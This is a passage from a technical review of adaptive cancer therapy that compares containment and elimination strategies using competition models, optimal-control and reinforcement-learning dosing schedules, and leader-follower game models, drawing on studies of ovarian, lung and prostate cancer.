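Standard carboplatin seemed to harm mice with all-resistant tumors. Untreated mice with these tumors survived a median of 15.25 weeks. The researchers suggest that the drug killed the last sensitive cells in the tumors, causing competitive release. Each group had two mice, so the apparent harm may be due to chance.

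Hockings and colleagues tracked resistant cells in patients through cell-free DNA, the fragments that cells release into the blood, because these cells do not give off light and platinum resistance has no common mutation that a blood test could detect. A resistant clone often has extra or missing stretches of chromosome, in a pattern that differs from patient to patient. The team's program, liquidCNA, compares samples from different times, identifies the changes that belong to the emerging clone, and estimates the clone's share of the tumor.

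Tested on blood and tissue from five patients on standard treatment, the method detected an emerging resistant clone in all of them. CA125, a blood marker of total tumor burden, was higher at the second of two samples when the clone's share had grown faster between them (correlation 0.94). Two of the patients had only two samples each, too few to separate a resistant clone reliably from measurement error.

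The method tracks resistant cells but does not measure how much resistance reduces their fitness. A fall in the resistant clone's share during a treatment break would be evidence of reduced fitness. ACTOv, a randomized trial of adaptive carboplatin in ovarian cancer, plans to collect up to 15 samples from each patient.

### Lung cancer cells without a clear cost

Kaznatcheev and colleagues studied lung cancer cells resistant to alectinib, a targeted drug. They grew resistant and sensitive cells separately and in six mixtures, and measured both populations every four hours for five days. They did this with and without the drug, and with and without fibroblasts, connective-tissue cells that are common in tumors.

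Without the drug or fibroblasts, sensitive and resistant cells grew about equally fast when they were apart. In mixtures, the resistant cells grew faster, especially when they were rare. When nearly all the cells around them were sensitive, they grew about 60 percent faster than the sensitive cells. Sensitive cells seemed to help the resistant ones rather than hold them back. In a tumor that behaved this way, a treatment break would increase the share of resistant cells.

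With fibroblasts present, sensitive and resistant cells each grew faster than the other when rare. The researchers estimated that the mixture would settle at about half of each. Resistant cells that started out rare would therefore become more common, even without the drug.

The researchers considered whether the resistant cells had acquired faster growth as a separate trait during their months in alectinib, but pointed out that the advantage did not appear when the cell types grew separately. They added that an oncologist would count both traits as resistance if together they let the tumor escape treatment.

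Garjani, Dubbeldam and colleagues (2026), in *Which evolutionary game-theoretic model best captures NSCLC dynamics?*, fitted models to the same cell counts. They separated each type's growth rate when uncrowded, the largest population the dish could support, and how strongly each type slowed the other. Fibroblasts had little effect on the first two but changed how the types affected each other, which measurements of each type alone would have missed. But the researchers took the growth rates and population limits from the separate cultures, so any change in these when the cells were mixed would also have appeared as competition.

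These experiments lasted five days, and Kaznatcheev and colleagues measured growth while the cells still had room to multiply. Hockings and colleagues' cisplatin-resistant cells also increased relative to sensitive ones while food was plentiful, then decreased relative to them when it was scarce. The resistant lung cancer cells might also decrease relative to sensitive ones in a crowded tumor, but Kaznatcheev and colleagues did not test that.

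*Measuring competitive exclusion in non-small cell lung cancer* (Farrokhian, Maltas and colleagues, 2020) did find a cost in cells resistant to another targeted drug, gefitinib, but its size depended on the mix of resistant and sensitive cells. Without the drug, resistant cells grew about 33 percent more slowly than sensitive ones in mostly resistant mixtures, but at nearly the same rate in mostly sensitive mixtures, according to *Evolutionary Games Have High Stakes in Treatment-Resistant Cancer* (2022), an article from the researchers' own institution, Cleveland Clinic. The cost was therefore smallest in the kind of mixture where adaptive therapy would begin.

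Maltas told the Cleveland Clinic that without gefitinib the sensitive cells would drive the resistant ones to extinction. In the paper, he and his colleagues call this outcome likely but not guaranteed. They warn that resistant cells may persist when rare, even if resistance has a substantial cost, and conclude that knowing the cost alone is not enough to predict which type will win.

### Inferring a cost from the tumor before treatment

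The Moffitt group had no direct measurements of the fitness cost of abiraterone resistance in prostate cancer cells, so they inferred one from the makeup of the tumors. *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022) argues that if sensitive cells dominate before treatment, they must be fitter than resistant cells without the drug. Ecologists similarly estimate fitness from how common each type is. This inference works if the types have lived together long enough for the fitter one to prevail.

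A tumor may not have had that long. Resistant cells could be rare simply because they arose late, after the sensitive population had already grown large. The model by Bozic and colleagues, used earlier to estimate resistance before treatment, assumes no cost at all and still gives only 25,000 resistant cells in a billion. With a cost c in growth, the expected number becomes:

X ≈ M × (u/s) × (1 − (M × s)^(−c)) / c

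As before, M is the number of cells, u the mutation rate, and s one minus the ratio of deaths to divisions. With the same values and a cost of one third, the formula gives about 4,200 resistant cells. Sensitive cells make up more than 99.99 percent of the tumor with or without the cost, so their dominance is not evidence of a cost.

The trial admitted only men whose PSA had fallen by at least half on abiraterone, which excluded men whose tumors were mostly resistant. That fall shows only that sensitive cells were common, though Zhang and colleagues cite it as evidence that they were fitter.

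The inference is somewhat more plausible for these men than for patients with untreated tumors, because these men were already on androgen deprivation, which should have favored androgen-independent cells. If such cells had been present for a long time and were still rare, something was probably limiting their growth, but PSA does not show how long they had been present.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that resistance will usually have a fitness cost, because cells must make and run the machinery behind it. Some melanoma cells come to depend on the drug they resist, which makes the cost very high. But we can't infer the size of the cost from a plausible mechanism, and the cost can disappear when food is plentiful, as it did in the ovarian cells.

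If repeated samples from similar patients show the resistant share of tumor cells falling during treatment breaks, researchers can reasonably assume that resistance puts cells at a disadvantage without the drug. Otherwise, they need to measure that disadvantage before relying on breaks to reduce the resistant share. They should use mixtures with few resistant cells, nutrients as scarce as in the tumor, and the fibroblasts that normally surround the cancer cells.

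## A two-population model of containment and elimination

Containment can gain time even when resistant cells are as fit as sensitive cells without treatment. The time gained depends on how crowded the tumor is, how many cells are already resistant, and how often sensitive cells become resistant. A model with two kinds of cells is enough to calculate the time gained.

### The competition equations

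Many models of adaptive therapy use the Lotka-Volterra competition equations, which ecologists use for species that share a limited resource. For S sensitive cells and R resistant cells in the absence of a drug, the equations are:

dS/dt = r_S × S × (1 − (S + α × R) / K_S)

dR/dt = r_R × R × (1 − (R + β × S) / K_R)

The left-hand side of each equation is the number of cells that population gains per day. The growth rates r_S and r_R apply when cells have unlimited room. The carrying capacities K_S and K_R are the sizes at which a tumor made of only one type would stop growing.

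The competition coefficients α and β compare crowding by the other type with crowding by a cell's own type. If β is 1, a sensitive cell slows the growth of resistant cells as much as another resistant cell would. If β is 2, the sensitive cell slows them twice as much, and if β is 0, it has no effect.

The expression in parentheses is the fraction of its full growth rate that a population achieves. If β is 1 and sensitive cells fill half the carrying capacity, a few resistant cells among them grow at about half their full rate.

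A drug changes only the first equation, but models differ in how. Zhang and colleagues assumed that abiraterone lowers the carrying capacity of sensitive cells by 90 percent, while others assume that a drug kills cells as they divide. These differences do not affect the comparison of the two extreme strategies in their ideal forms. Elimination sets S to zero at the start. Containment removes just enough sensitive cells to keep the whole tumor at a fixed size, N0, until only resistant cells are left.

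### An example with no cost of resistance

In the simplest case, the two types differ only in their response to the drug. They have the same growth rate r and carrying capacity K, and both competition coefficients are 1. The growth rate is 0.027 per day. *Turnover modulates the need for a cost of resistance in adaptive therapy*, by Strobl, West and colleagues, took this value from the Moffitt group's model of prostate cancer. The tumor starts with N0 cells, of which 1 percent are resistant, so R0 = 0.01 × N0. Treatment fails when the number of resistant cells reaches N0.

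After elimination, the resistant cells compete only with each other. Their equation becomes dR/dt = r × R × (1 − R/K), and they reach N0 after:

t = (1/r) × ln[(N0 / (K − N0)) × ((K − R0) / R0)]

Under containment, the total stays at N0, so the resistant cells grow at a constant rate of r × (1 − N0/K). They reach N0 after:

t = ln(N0/R0) / [r × (1 − N0/K)]

The results depend heavily on how full the tumor is at the start:

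| Tumor size at the start | Elimination fails after | Containment fails after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of capacity | 171 days | 172 days | 1.01 |
| 10% of capacity | 174 days | 190 days | 1.09 |
| 50% of capacity | 196 days | 341 days | 1.74 |
| 75% of capacity | 222 days | 682 days | 3.08 |

The resistant cells must double 6.6 times to grow from 1 percent of N0 to N0. In a tumor contained at 1 percent of capacity, each doubling takes 26 days, about the same as with no sensitive cells. At half of capacity, each doubling takes 51 days, and at three quarters, 103 days. After elimination, the first doublings take about 26 days in every case, and growth slows only once the resistant cells start to crowd each other.

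In this model, containment gains much time only when the tumor is near its carrying capacity. If the tumor is at a tenth of that capacity, containment would leave the patient with a larger tumor for six months and gain about two weeks.

The gain is also larger when a smaller fraction of the cells is resistant at the start. At half of capacity, containment gains about 60 days if 10 percent of the cells are initially resistant, 145 days if 1 percent are, and 230 days if 0.1 percent are.

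Strobl and colleagues also simulated more realistic treatments, comparing AT50 with continuous dosing and defining progression as growth to more than 20 percent above the tumor's starting size. Without a cost of resistance, AT50 delayed progression by 3 to 104 days when 1 percent of the cells were resistant, depending on how full the tumor was, and by 19 to 211 days when 0.1 percent were. When 10 percent were resistant, the tumors never shrank by half, so the drug never stopped and the two treatments were identical. AT50 gains less time than perfect containment partly because it lets the tumor shrink by half, which weakens the competition.

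### Viossat and Noble's general result

Viossat and Noble (2021), in *A theoretical analysis of tumour containment*, proved that containment has an advantage in a much wider class of models. Their main assumptions were that sensitive cells grow without the drug and higher doses slow them more, that the drug has no effect on resistant cells, that adding sensitive cells never makes resistant cells grow faster, and that mutations after treatment starts are too few to matter.

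Under these assumptions, a tumor stays within a given size limit longest if treatment holds it at that limit until no sensitive cells remain. Killing all the sensitive cells at once fails soonest among treatments that eliminate them before the tumor exceeds the limit. The drug cannot harm resistant cells, so only competition slows them, and competition is strongest when the tumor contains as many sensitive cells as the size limit allows.

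The proof does not show how much longer containment works than elimination. If sensitive cells have no effect on resistant ones, the assumptions still hold, but both strategies fail at the same time.

The size of the gain depends on how growth slows as a tumor gets larger. In the Lotka-Volterra equations, growth per cell falls linearly as the number of cells rises. Viossat and Noble mostly used the Gompertz law instead, in which growth per cell is ρ × ln(K/N), where N is the total number of cells and ρ is a constant. They cite evidence that this law describes tumor growth better than a linear decline does.

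Their example is a tumor of 10 billion cells with a carrying capacity of 2 trillion, so it is 0.5 percent full. About 230,000 of its cells are resistant. Instant elimination fails after 186 days and perfect containment after 340. With the straight-line rule and the same starting numbers, containment would last less than half a percent longer than elimination.

Under the Gompertz law, cutting the tumor from 10 billion cells to 230,000 triples the growth rate of each remaining cell. Under the straight-line rule, the growth rate barely changes, because even at 10 billion cells the tumor is at only 0.5 percent of its maximum size and has plenty of room to grow. But a law that fits the growth of whole tumors may not describe a few resistant cells scattered through tissue that treatment has damaged. Viossat and Noble suggest measuring directly how much faster resistant cells grow once the sensitive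 cells are gone.

They also simulated treatments with the dose capped at twice the level that would hold a fully sensitive tumor steady. The table shows how many days passed before the tumor exceeded each of three sizes: its starting size, the 70 billion cells they took as the most a patient could tolerate, and a lethal size of 500 billion cells.

| Treatment | Starting size | 70 billion cells | 500 billion cells |
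|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 77 | 226 |
| Maximum tolerated dose | 236 | 314 | 463 |
| Containment at the starting size | 318 | 418 | 568 |
| On-off dosing between half and all of the starting size | 317 | 398 | 547 |
| Containment at 70 billion cells | 0 | 580 | 767 |

The maximum tolerated dose controls the tumor for longer than instant elimination would, because the sensitive cells take time to die and keep competing while they do. Containment lasts 22 days less than in its ideal form. As the share of sensitive cells falls, doctors need a higher dose to keep the tumor's size steady, and they reach the maximum dose when half of the tumor is resistant.

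Containing the tumor only after it has grown sevenfold gives the longest survival in the table, but Viossat and Noble recommend that trials begin with containment at the starting size or another fairly small size, because the clinical evidence is still limited. Containing a tumor just below its lethal size would maximize survival in theory, but they call it extremely dangerous, because the patient would soon die if the doctor overestimated that size.

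By their numbers, the lethal size is a quarter of the carrying capacity, so the tumor in the earlier example, at half of capacity, would already have killed the patient. Strobl and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by distinguishing the capacity of the whole body from that of the tissue around a tumor. A solid tumor is probably far below the body's capacity but may be close to the local tissue's, and different parts of the same tumor may have different limits. These limits also change, for example when the tumor gains new blood vessels. Nobody can therefore look up a patient's carrying capacity and use it to calculate how much time containment would gain.

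### Cell turnover and the cost of resistance

A lower growth rate in resistant cells delays failure under both strategies. In the example, resistant cells growing 30 percent more slowly make each strategy last 43 percent longer, so the ratio of the two times to failure stays the same. The ratio does change if the model includes turnover, the steady death of tumor cells from causes such as immune attack or poor blood supply.

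Strobl and colleagues added a death rate d that is the same for both types and does not depend on crowding. With equal capacities and competition coefficients of 1, the equation for resistant cells becomes:

dR/dt = r_R × R × (1 − (S + R)/K) − d × R

The next table shows the results of this equation for the tumor at half of capacity, with 1 percent of its cells resistant. In the cases with turnover, d is a quarter of the sensitive cells' growth rate, or 0.00675 per day.

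| Turnover | Cost in growth | Elimination fails after | Containment fails after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 196 days | 341 days | 1.74 |
| None | 30% | 280 days | 487 days | 1.74 |
| 25% | None | 281 days | 682 days | 2.43 |
| 25% | 30% | 502 days | 1,706 days | 3.40 |

If resistance doesn't slow division, resistant cells divide at close to 0.027 per day right after elimination, and deaths offset a quarter of those divisions. Under containment, crowding has already lowered the division rate to 0.0135 per day, so the same death rate offsets half. If resistance also slows division by 30 percent, the rate under containment falls to 0.00945 per day, and deaths offset 71 percent.

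In their simulations of AT50, Strobl and colleagues likewise found that a large cost of resistance added little when turnover was low, while high turnover produced a substantial gain even without a cost. *Spatial structure impacts adaptive therapy by shaping intra-tumoral competition* reports that, in a model that tracks cell positions, a cost also did little to strengthen competition when there was no turnover.

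The longest gains in these simulations should be read with some caution. If turnover is high enough, resistant cells alone can never grow back to the size that counts as progression, so continuous treatment also controls the tumor forever. Strobl and colleagues point out that adaptive therapy has the largest advantage in tumors that continuous treatment only just fails to cure. Some real patients with such tumors might have been cured by the standard dose.

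Containment can last forever where elimination would fail only if sensitive cells slow resistant cells more than resistant cells slow each other. Viossat and Noble showed that β must exceed K_R divided by the size at which doctors hold the tumor. β must therefore be above 2 if that size is half of K_R, and above 10 if it is a tenth of K_R. They think most tumors would need an effect this strong for permanent containment.

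Strobl and colleagues looked for the effect of turnover in PSA records from 67 men who had received intermittent androgen deprivation for prostate cancer. For each man, they estimated turnover, the growth rate of resistant cells, how close the tumor was to its carrying capacity, and the share of resistant cells. They excluded 15 men whose records the model could not fit. Neither turnover nor the cost of resistance alone differed significantly between men who relapsed and those who did not, but their sum was lower in the men who relapsed.

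This is weak evidence, because nobody measured turnover or cost in these men. Men with a high estimate for turnover tended to have a low estimate for cost. The researchers read this as a real trade-off, but the pattern would also appear if turnover and cost had such similar effects on PSA that the model could not separate them. Browning, Crossley and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive therapy under parametric, structural, and measurement uncertainty*, warn that such ambiguity can make the model's predictions unreliable.

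Other models disagree about the role of turnover. The simulations in *In Silico Investigations of Multi-Drug Adaptive Therapy Protocols* gave cells the same doubling time at high and low turnover, to separate the effect of turnover from that of slower growth. Turnover then made little difference under most schedules, and the cost of resistance mattered more. *Darwinian Approaches for Cancer Treatment*, a review, describes a Lotka-Volterra model of colorectal cancer in which adaptive therapy gained almost nothing unless resistant cells were much less fit. Containment may therefore gain too little time in a tumor with weak competition unless resistance has a fitness cost.

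### New resistant cells from the surviving population

The main theoretical objection to containment is that the surviving sensitive cells can become resistant. Hansen, Woods and Read (2017), in *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent*, compared this harm with the benefit of competition. They described their model in terms of an infection but intended it for cancer too.

Let ε be the chance that a division of a sensitive cell produces a resistant one. With equal growth rates and no cost, a contained population of S sensitive cells has two effects on the number of resistant cells per day:

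Prevented by competition: r × R × S / K

Added by mutation: ε × r × S × (1 − N0/K)

The two are equal when:

R = ε × (K − N0)

Hansen and colleagues call this number of resistant cells the balance threshold. Above it, sensitive cells prevent more resistance than they create, and containment controls the tumor for longer than elimination does. Below it, sensitive cells cause a net increase in resistance at first.

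For a tumor of a billion cells at half its capacity, with a mutation rate of one in ten million, the threshold is 100 resistant cells. The earlier estimate for a tumor of this size was 25,000 resistant cells, so competition matters far more than mutation. The threshold is 900 at a tenth of capacity and 9,900 at 1 percent, still below the estimate.

A tumor that starts below the threshold can go either way. Containment lets resistant cells build up faster at first, then slows them once they become numerous. With mutation included, the time until containment fails is approximately:

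t = ln[1 / (R0/N0 + ε)] / [r × (1 − N0/K)]

Mutation therefore has about the same effect as raising the starting share of resistant cells by ε. Suppose only 10 of the billion cells are resistant. At half of capacity, elimination fails after 708 days and containment after 1,187, so containment still lasts longer despite starting below the threshold. At a tenth of capacity, elimination fails after 686 days and containment after 659.

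If no cell is resistant yet, elimination cures the patient, whereas containment at half of capacity would allow resistant cells to arise and fail after a little over three years. Hansen and colleagues add that their equations leave out chance, which matters when there are only a few resistant cells. Ten such cells might all die out, or one might start multiplying early.

Containment can be harder to justify in this model when resistance slows cell division. If resistant cells divide half as fast, competition prevents only half as many of their divisions, while sensitive cells produce new mutants as quickly as before, so the balance threshold doubles. If resistance instead makes cells more vulnerable to crowding, the threshold falls.

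Viossat and Noble found that random mutations during treatment made little difference to their result, but they did not study mutations caused by the drug itself. Resistance that needs no mutation may arise much more often than random mutations do. If one division in a thousand produced a resistant cell, the tumor with 25,000 resistant cells at a tenth of capacity would last 396 days under elimination but only 283 under containment.

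### When containment lasts longer

The models so far measure only the time until a tumor becomes too large, but Browning and colleagues also considered the chance that it spreads. They assumed that every cell on the tumor's surface is equally likely to start a metastasis, a new tumor elsewhere in the body, so the risk rises as the two-thirds power of the number of cells. Adaptive therapy reliably delayed progression in the simulated patients who eventually progressed, but it could do worse than continuous treatment once they took metastasis into account.

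In the original example at half of capacity, this rule gives about five times as many expected metastases before failure under containment as under elimination, partly because containment takes longer to fail.

Containment should outlast elimination when the following conditions hold. A cost of resistance can help, but it is not one of them.

- The strongest tolerable treatment would leave resistant cells behind, and there are enough of them to exceed the balance threshold or come close to it.
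- Resistant cells are still a small minority. Otherwise there are too few sensitive cells for doctors to control the tumor's size with the drug.
- Sensitive cells slow resistant ones substantially at a tumor size the patient can live with, and the added risk of metastasis at that size does not outweigh the time gained.
- Sensitive cells rarely become resistant during treatment. Wu and colleagues add that if the drug puts them into a tolerant state, they must quickly become sensitive again during breaks.
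- The drug has almost no effect on resistant cells. If it still slows them, Viossat and Noble found that switching to the maximum dose before containment fails may work better than containment alone.
- Sensitive cells do not help resistant ones, for example by exhausting the immune system. Mokari and Morsky (2026), in *Strategies for tumor elimination and control under immune evasion and chemotherapy resistance*, build on an earlier model in which immune cells suppress a tumor below a critical size but lose control of a larger one. In such a tumor, killing enough sensitive cells to get below that size could let the immune system suppress the resistant cells too.

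## Calculating the best schedule, and treatment as a leader-follower game

Elimination and containment are two of the many ways to give a drug over months or years. Optimal control is a branch of mathematics for finding, among all possible schedules, the one that best meets a stated goal. In cancer treatment, a schedule is a dose D(t) for every time t, from 0 (no drug) to 1 (the maximum tolerated dose). The competition equations predict how sensitive and resistant cells will respond. The best schedule depends heavily on the goal, which the researcher has to choose.

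### How the goal changes the schedule

If N(t) is the size of the tumor and L is the largest size the patient can tolerate, a researcher might choose any of these goals:

- Smallest tumor at a fixed date T: minimize N(T).
- Longest time to progression: maximize the time until N exceeds L.
- Least drug: minimize the total dose up to T, while keeping N at or below L.

A schedule chosen to give the smallest tumor on a fixed date can let the tumor grow back sooner than containment would. Take the earlier example of a tumor at half of its carrying capacity, with 1 percent resistant cells and no cost of resistance, and assume the drug can kill all the sensitive cells at once. Killing them on day 0 leaves a tumor at 14 percent of its starting size on day 100. Holding the tumor steady until day 100 and then killing them leaves only 4 percent, because crowding slows the resistant cells during those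 100 days. But every remaining cell is resistant, and the tumor returns to its starting size around day 245, whereas continued containment would have lasted until day 341.

If the goal is the longest time to progression, the best schedule holds the tumor at the size limit, according to Viossat and Noble's result. If the goal is to use the least drug, the best schedule is similar. It would be no drug at all if tumor size were unlimited, but with a limit it is usually to wait until the tumor reaches that size and then give just enough drug to stop further growth. This takes relatively little drug because a crowded tumor grows slowly.

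According to Cunningham, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal control to develop therapeutic strategies for metastatic castrate resistant prostate cancer*, most early studies tried to make the tumor as small as possible. Martin and colleagues instead looked for the schedule that kept a patient alive longest. They tried three laws of tumor growth, according to the review *The Contribution of Evolutionary Game Theory to Understanding and Treating Cancer*. Under the Gompertz law, keeping the tumor large doubled or tripled survival. Under exponential and logistic growth, the tumor's size during treatment made little difference. They concluded that a doctor could keep the tumor large without knowing which law it followed, since this was the best strategy under one law and nearly the best under the others.

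That conclusion assumes that a large tumor does no other harm. Soboleva, Grossmann and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing evolutionary cancer therapy to the clinic*, list more mutations, new metastases and severe symptoms among the risks of letting a tumor grow. If sensitive cells restrain resistant ones less than the model assumes, the patient takes these risks for little or no gain.

Holding the tumor at its limit also means that any delay in treatment lets it grow past that limit. If the doctor in the example stopped the drug just below the limit and saw the patient again 28 days later, the tumor would have grown by 36 percent, well above the 20 percent that often counts as progression.

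### Schedules for castration-resistant prostate cancer

Cunningham and colleagues' 2018 study used the Moffitt group's model of prostate cancer, with cells that produce testosterone, cells that depend on it and cells that need none. The researchers simulated three patients, whose tumors contained almost no testosterone-independent cells, about 3.5 percent and about 21 percent. They compared continuous abiraterone at the maximum dose with schedules that pursued other goals:

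- the smallest tumor achievable with 20 percent of the usual total dose
- the least variation in tumor size
- the fewest resistant cells

Continuous high doses, and other schedules aimed at a cure, sped up the release of resistant cells. Restrained dosing gave long-term control.

The competition coefficients behind these results were rough estimates. The researchers ranked them using published studies and the judgment of prostate oncologists, then assigned values between 0.4 and 0.9. Twenty-two combinations fit the ranking, and the researchers analyzed three of them.

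In a follow-up study, *Optimal control to reach eco-evolutionary stability in metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*, Cunningham, Thuijsman and colleagues (2020) asked whether doctors could hold the tumor steady permanently. They found that this was impossible with one of the original combinations, because the tumor had no stable state below a lethal size. They therefore raised one coefficient, the effect of testosterone-producing cells on resistant cells, from 0.9 to 2. They chose 2 because it made a tolerable stable state possible while leaving resistant cells in at least some such states. They acknowledged that nobody knows the true value in patients, though one experiment with two breast cancer cell lines suggested a coefficient as high as 12.6.

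The researchers then calculated the dosing schedule that would bring each of 100 simulated tumors closest to a stable state over time. On average, the best schedule began with little or no drug and slowly increased the dose. In 13 of the 100 cases, the tumor still passed the lethal size on the way.

A doctor could not follow these exact schedules without knowing the makeup of the tumor, so the researchers tested a simpler rule called dose titration. Every 100 days, the doctor raises the dose by a tenth of the maximum if the tumor is more than 10 percent above a target size, and lowers it by the same amount if the tumor is more than 10 percent below. They simulated 10,000 tumors over about 27 years under this rule and two other strategies. The tumors had a carrying capacity of 10,000 units, and a patient died if the tumor exceeded 9,000.

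| Strategy | Patients who died | Average time to death among them |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum tolerated dose | 100% | 667 days |
| AT50 | 89% | 816 days |
| Titration from the full dose, target at starting size | 91% | 1,113 days |
| Titration from zero, target at starting size | 76% | 1,413 days |
| Titration from zero, target at 7,000 units | 34% | 1,108 days |

Titration toward the large target did best because it preserved many testosterone-producing cells. One simulated patient received no drug for more than 500 days while his tumor grew to 7,700 units.

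With titration from zero, some patients also died of tumors the drug could still have treated. When the target was the starting size, at least a fifth of the tumor cells were still sensitive in about 40 percent of the patients who died, compared with 18 percent when the target was 7,000 units. Cunningham and colleagues advise against low starting doses for patients who already have symptoms from a large tumor.

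The survival figures don't predict outcomes for real patients, because the starting tumors were random mixtures of the three cell types and permanent control depended on a coefficient chosen to make it possible. Gradual titration also did well with three other sets of coefficients that allowed a stable state. These results support titration if a stable state exists, but they give no evidence that real tumors have one.

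### Schedules learned from simulated patients

Reinforcement learning can find a schedule without solving the equations directly. A program treats many simulated patients, receives a reward when they do well, and gradually favors the decisions that earn more reward. The review *How AI Can Advance Mathematical Biology* describes how Gallagher and colleagues used this approach in 2024 to find personalized rules for adaptive therapy. Their program combined reinforcement learning with a neural network and trained on mathematical models of tumors.

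Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* that researchers had mostly tested such programs in the same models they used to train them. They trained their own schedulers on a model of abiraterone treatment that the Moffitt group had fitted to PSA records from 32 men, then tested how the schedulers performed when the model or the measurements were wrong.

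Their scheduler decided every 28 days whether to give abiraterone, using only the patient's PSA history and its own earlier decisions. It earned one point for every month without progression, up to 65 months. As in the abiraterone trial, every patient started on the drug and had to restart it whenever PSA returned to its original level. A tumor counted as having progressed when it was at least 20 percent above its starting size, even during a break from the drug.

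Among 1,000 new simulated patients, the average time to progression was 50.4 months under the learned schedule, compared with 29.6 under AT50 and 15.8 under continuous treatment. The learned schedule used about the same amount of drug as AT50 but gave it in shorter, more frequent courses. Under AT50, 28 percent of patients progressed more than three months earlier than they would have under continuous treatment, compared with 0.2 percent under the learned schedule.

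Much of the scheduler's advantage over AT50 came from how progression was defined. When Xie and colleagues counted progression only if the tumor grew during treatment, as the abiraterone trial did, AT50 reached 52.6 months and a scheduler trained for this definition reached 53.8. A rule that withheld the drug whenever permitted matched it exactly. The scheduler therefore helped mainly by preventing tumors from growing too large between monthly visits.

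The researchers trained another version of the scheduler against an adversary, a program that could change how strongly the cells competed and how fast they grew. In a set share of months, it chose the most harmful of 32 combinations of these values. The table shows the average number of months without progression.

| Test condition | Continuous treatment | AT50 | Scheduler trained on the fixed model | Scheduler trained against an adversary |
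|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model as fitted | 15.8 | 29.6 | 50.4 | 48.8 |
| Random PSA errors of up to about 20% | 15.8 | 16.5 | 33.0 | 38.7 |
| Adversary acts in a quarter of months | 15.7 | 17.9 | 39.1 | 46.6 |
| Adversary acts every month | 12.7 | 11.7 | 17.5 | 23.3 |

Training against an adversary shortened the scheduler's result by less than two months when the model was right and lengthened it by 6 to 7 months when the adversary acted. A third version, trained on inaccurate PSA values, did best when the PSA values contained errors, at 44.5 months.

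Even the adversary worked within the same two-population equations. In the fitted model, a sensitive cell slows the growth of resistant cells six times as much as another resistant cell does. Viossat and Noble's condition then implies that a tumor held above one sixth of its carrying capacity could stay under control forever. This helps explain why 61.5 percent of the patients on the original scheduler had not progressed after 65 months. If sensitive cells in real tumors compete less strongly, all the adaptive schedules will gain less time.

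To make schedules easier to follow, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Single-threshold–guided adaptive cancer therapy with partial-cycle treatment* to keep a long, fixed interval between tests and give the drug for only part of each interval, so that patients need fewer visits.

### The physician as leader

Doctors and cancer cells respond to each other, so some researchers describe treatment as a game. Heinrich von Stackelberg, a German economist, studied markets in which one firm moves first and the others follow. The leading firm can work out how its rivals will respond to each of its options, then choose the one with the best result after they respond.

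*Stackelberg evolutionary game theory* (Stein, Salvioli and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to managing evolving populations, such as fish stocks or agricultural pests. The manager can plan ahead, but the population can only adapt to the conditions it meets. Stein and colleagues argue that constant aggressive action is often the manager's worst strategy.

In cancer treatment, the physician is the leader. A physician who repeats the maximum dose of one drug until the tumor progresses makes little use of this position, because the treatment changes only after the cells have adapted to it. *Stackelberg Evolutionary Games of Cancer Treatment* (Salvioli, Garjani and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier advice from Staňková and colleagues that the physician should set a clear goal, plan for resistance in advance, and revise the plan after seeing how patients respond.

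### A worked example

Salvioli and colleagues turned the game into equations for a tumor that doctors can stabilize but not cure. The physician gives a constant dose m, between 0 and 1. The tumor has S sensitive cells and R potentially resistant cells, which can evolve any resistance level u from zero upward. With K as the carrying capacity, the payoff of a resistant cell is its growth rate:

0.45 × e^(−0.8u) × (1 − (R + 0.9 × S)/K) − 0.01 − m/(2 + 10u)

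The last term is the rate at which the drug kills resistant cells. More resistance lowers this rate but also slows growth. For sensitive cells, u is zero and the crowding term is S + 0.15 × R.

The physician's payoff is a score for the patient's quality of life:

Q = 1 − 0.5 × (N/K)² − 0.25 × u² − 0.25 × m²

N is the total number of cells. The score falls as the tumor grows, as the cells become more resistant, and as the dose rises. It applies only if the tumor settles at or below 70 percent of its carrying capacity, because anything larger counts as progression.

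For any dose high enough to cause resistance, the cells evolve toward the level:

u = −0.2 − 5m + √(25m² + 12.5m)

At the full dose, this gives a resistance level of 0.92. The drug then kills resistant cells less than a fifth as fast as it kills sensitive ones, but resistance has cut their maximum growth rate by more than half. The sensitive cells die out, and the resistant cells settle at 54 percent of carrying capacity.

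A physician who only reacts takes the current resistance level as fixed and chooses the dose with the highest score. Starting from the full dose, this physician sees a resistance level of 0.92 and lowers the dose to 0.715. The cells then evolve to a resistance level of 0.885, and the physician raises the dose to 0.716, after which neither the dose nor the resistance level changes.

A physician who anticipates the cells' response uses the formula for u to predict where the cells will settle at each dose, then picks the dose with the best final score. Because a lower dose leads to less resistance, this physician reduces the dose to 0.654, below which the tumor would exceed the limit.

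| Physician | Dose | Resistance level | Tumor size, share of capacity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the maximum dose | 1.00 | 0.92 | 54% | 0.391 |
| Reacts | 0.716 | 0.885 | 67% | 0.453 |
| Anticipates | 0.654 | 0.874 | 70% | 0.457 |

Salvioli and colleagues emphasize that the anticipating physician gets the best score and the maximum dose gets the worst. But nearly all the improvement over the maximum dose comes from lowering the dose to reduce side effects, which the reacting physician also does. Anticipating the cells' evolution improves the score by only a further 0.004. If the score did not penalize resistance itself, both physicians would choose the same dose, because the cells evolve to a level of resistance at which a small change no longer affects the tumor's size.

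The maximum dose also produces the smallest tumor, so a physician who cared only about tumor size would choose it. The model compares tumors at steady state, which is possible because the drug still kills some resistant cells. Planning ahead can help more when the drug has no effect on resistant cells and they eventually escape control. In the earlier example of a tumor at half of capacity, containment gained 145 days over elimination.

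The anticipating physician's dose leaves the tumor exactly at the progression limit, so a small error in predicting the cells' response would let the tumor exceed it. Salvioli and colleagues reply that the physician could notice the growth and raise the dose a little. They acknowledge that reaching a stable state requires frequent measurements of the tumor's size and composition. Soboleva and colleagues add that knowing certain traits, such as how quickly a tumor adapts, would improve the models, but these traits cannot yet be measured directly.

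### Cells that do not choose

Treatment can be modeled as a game even though cells don't choose their strategies. Zhang and colleagues define a cell's strategy as a trait it inherits and its payoff as its survival and growth. Cells with more successful traits leave more descendants, which shifts the population toward those traits. In Salvioli and colleagues' model, the cells' "best response" is the resistance level at which this shift stops, and the doses calculated from the equations don't depend on calling the model a game.

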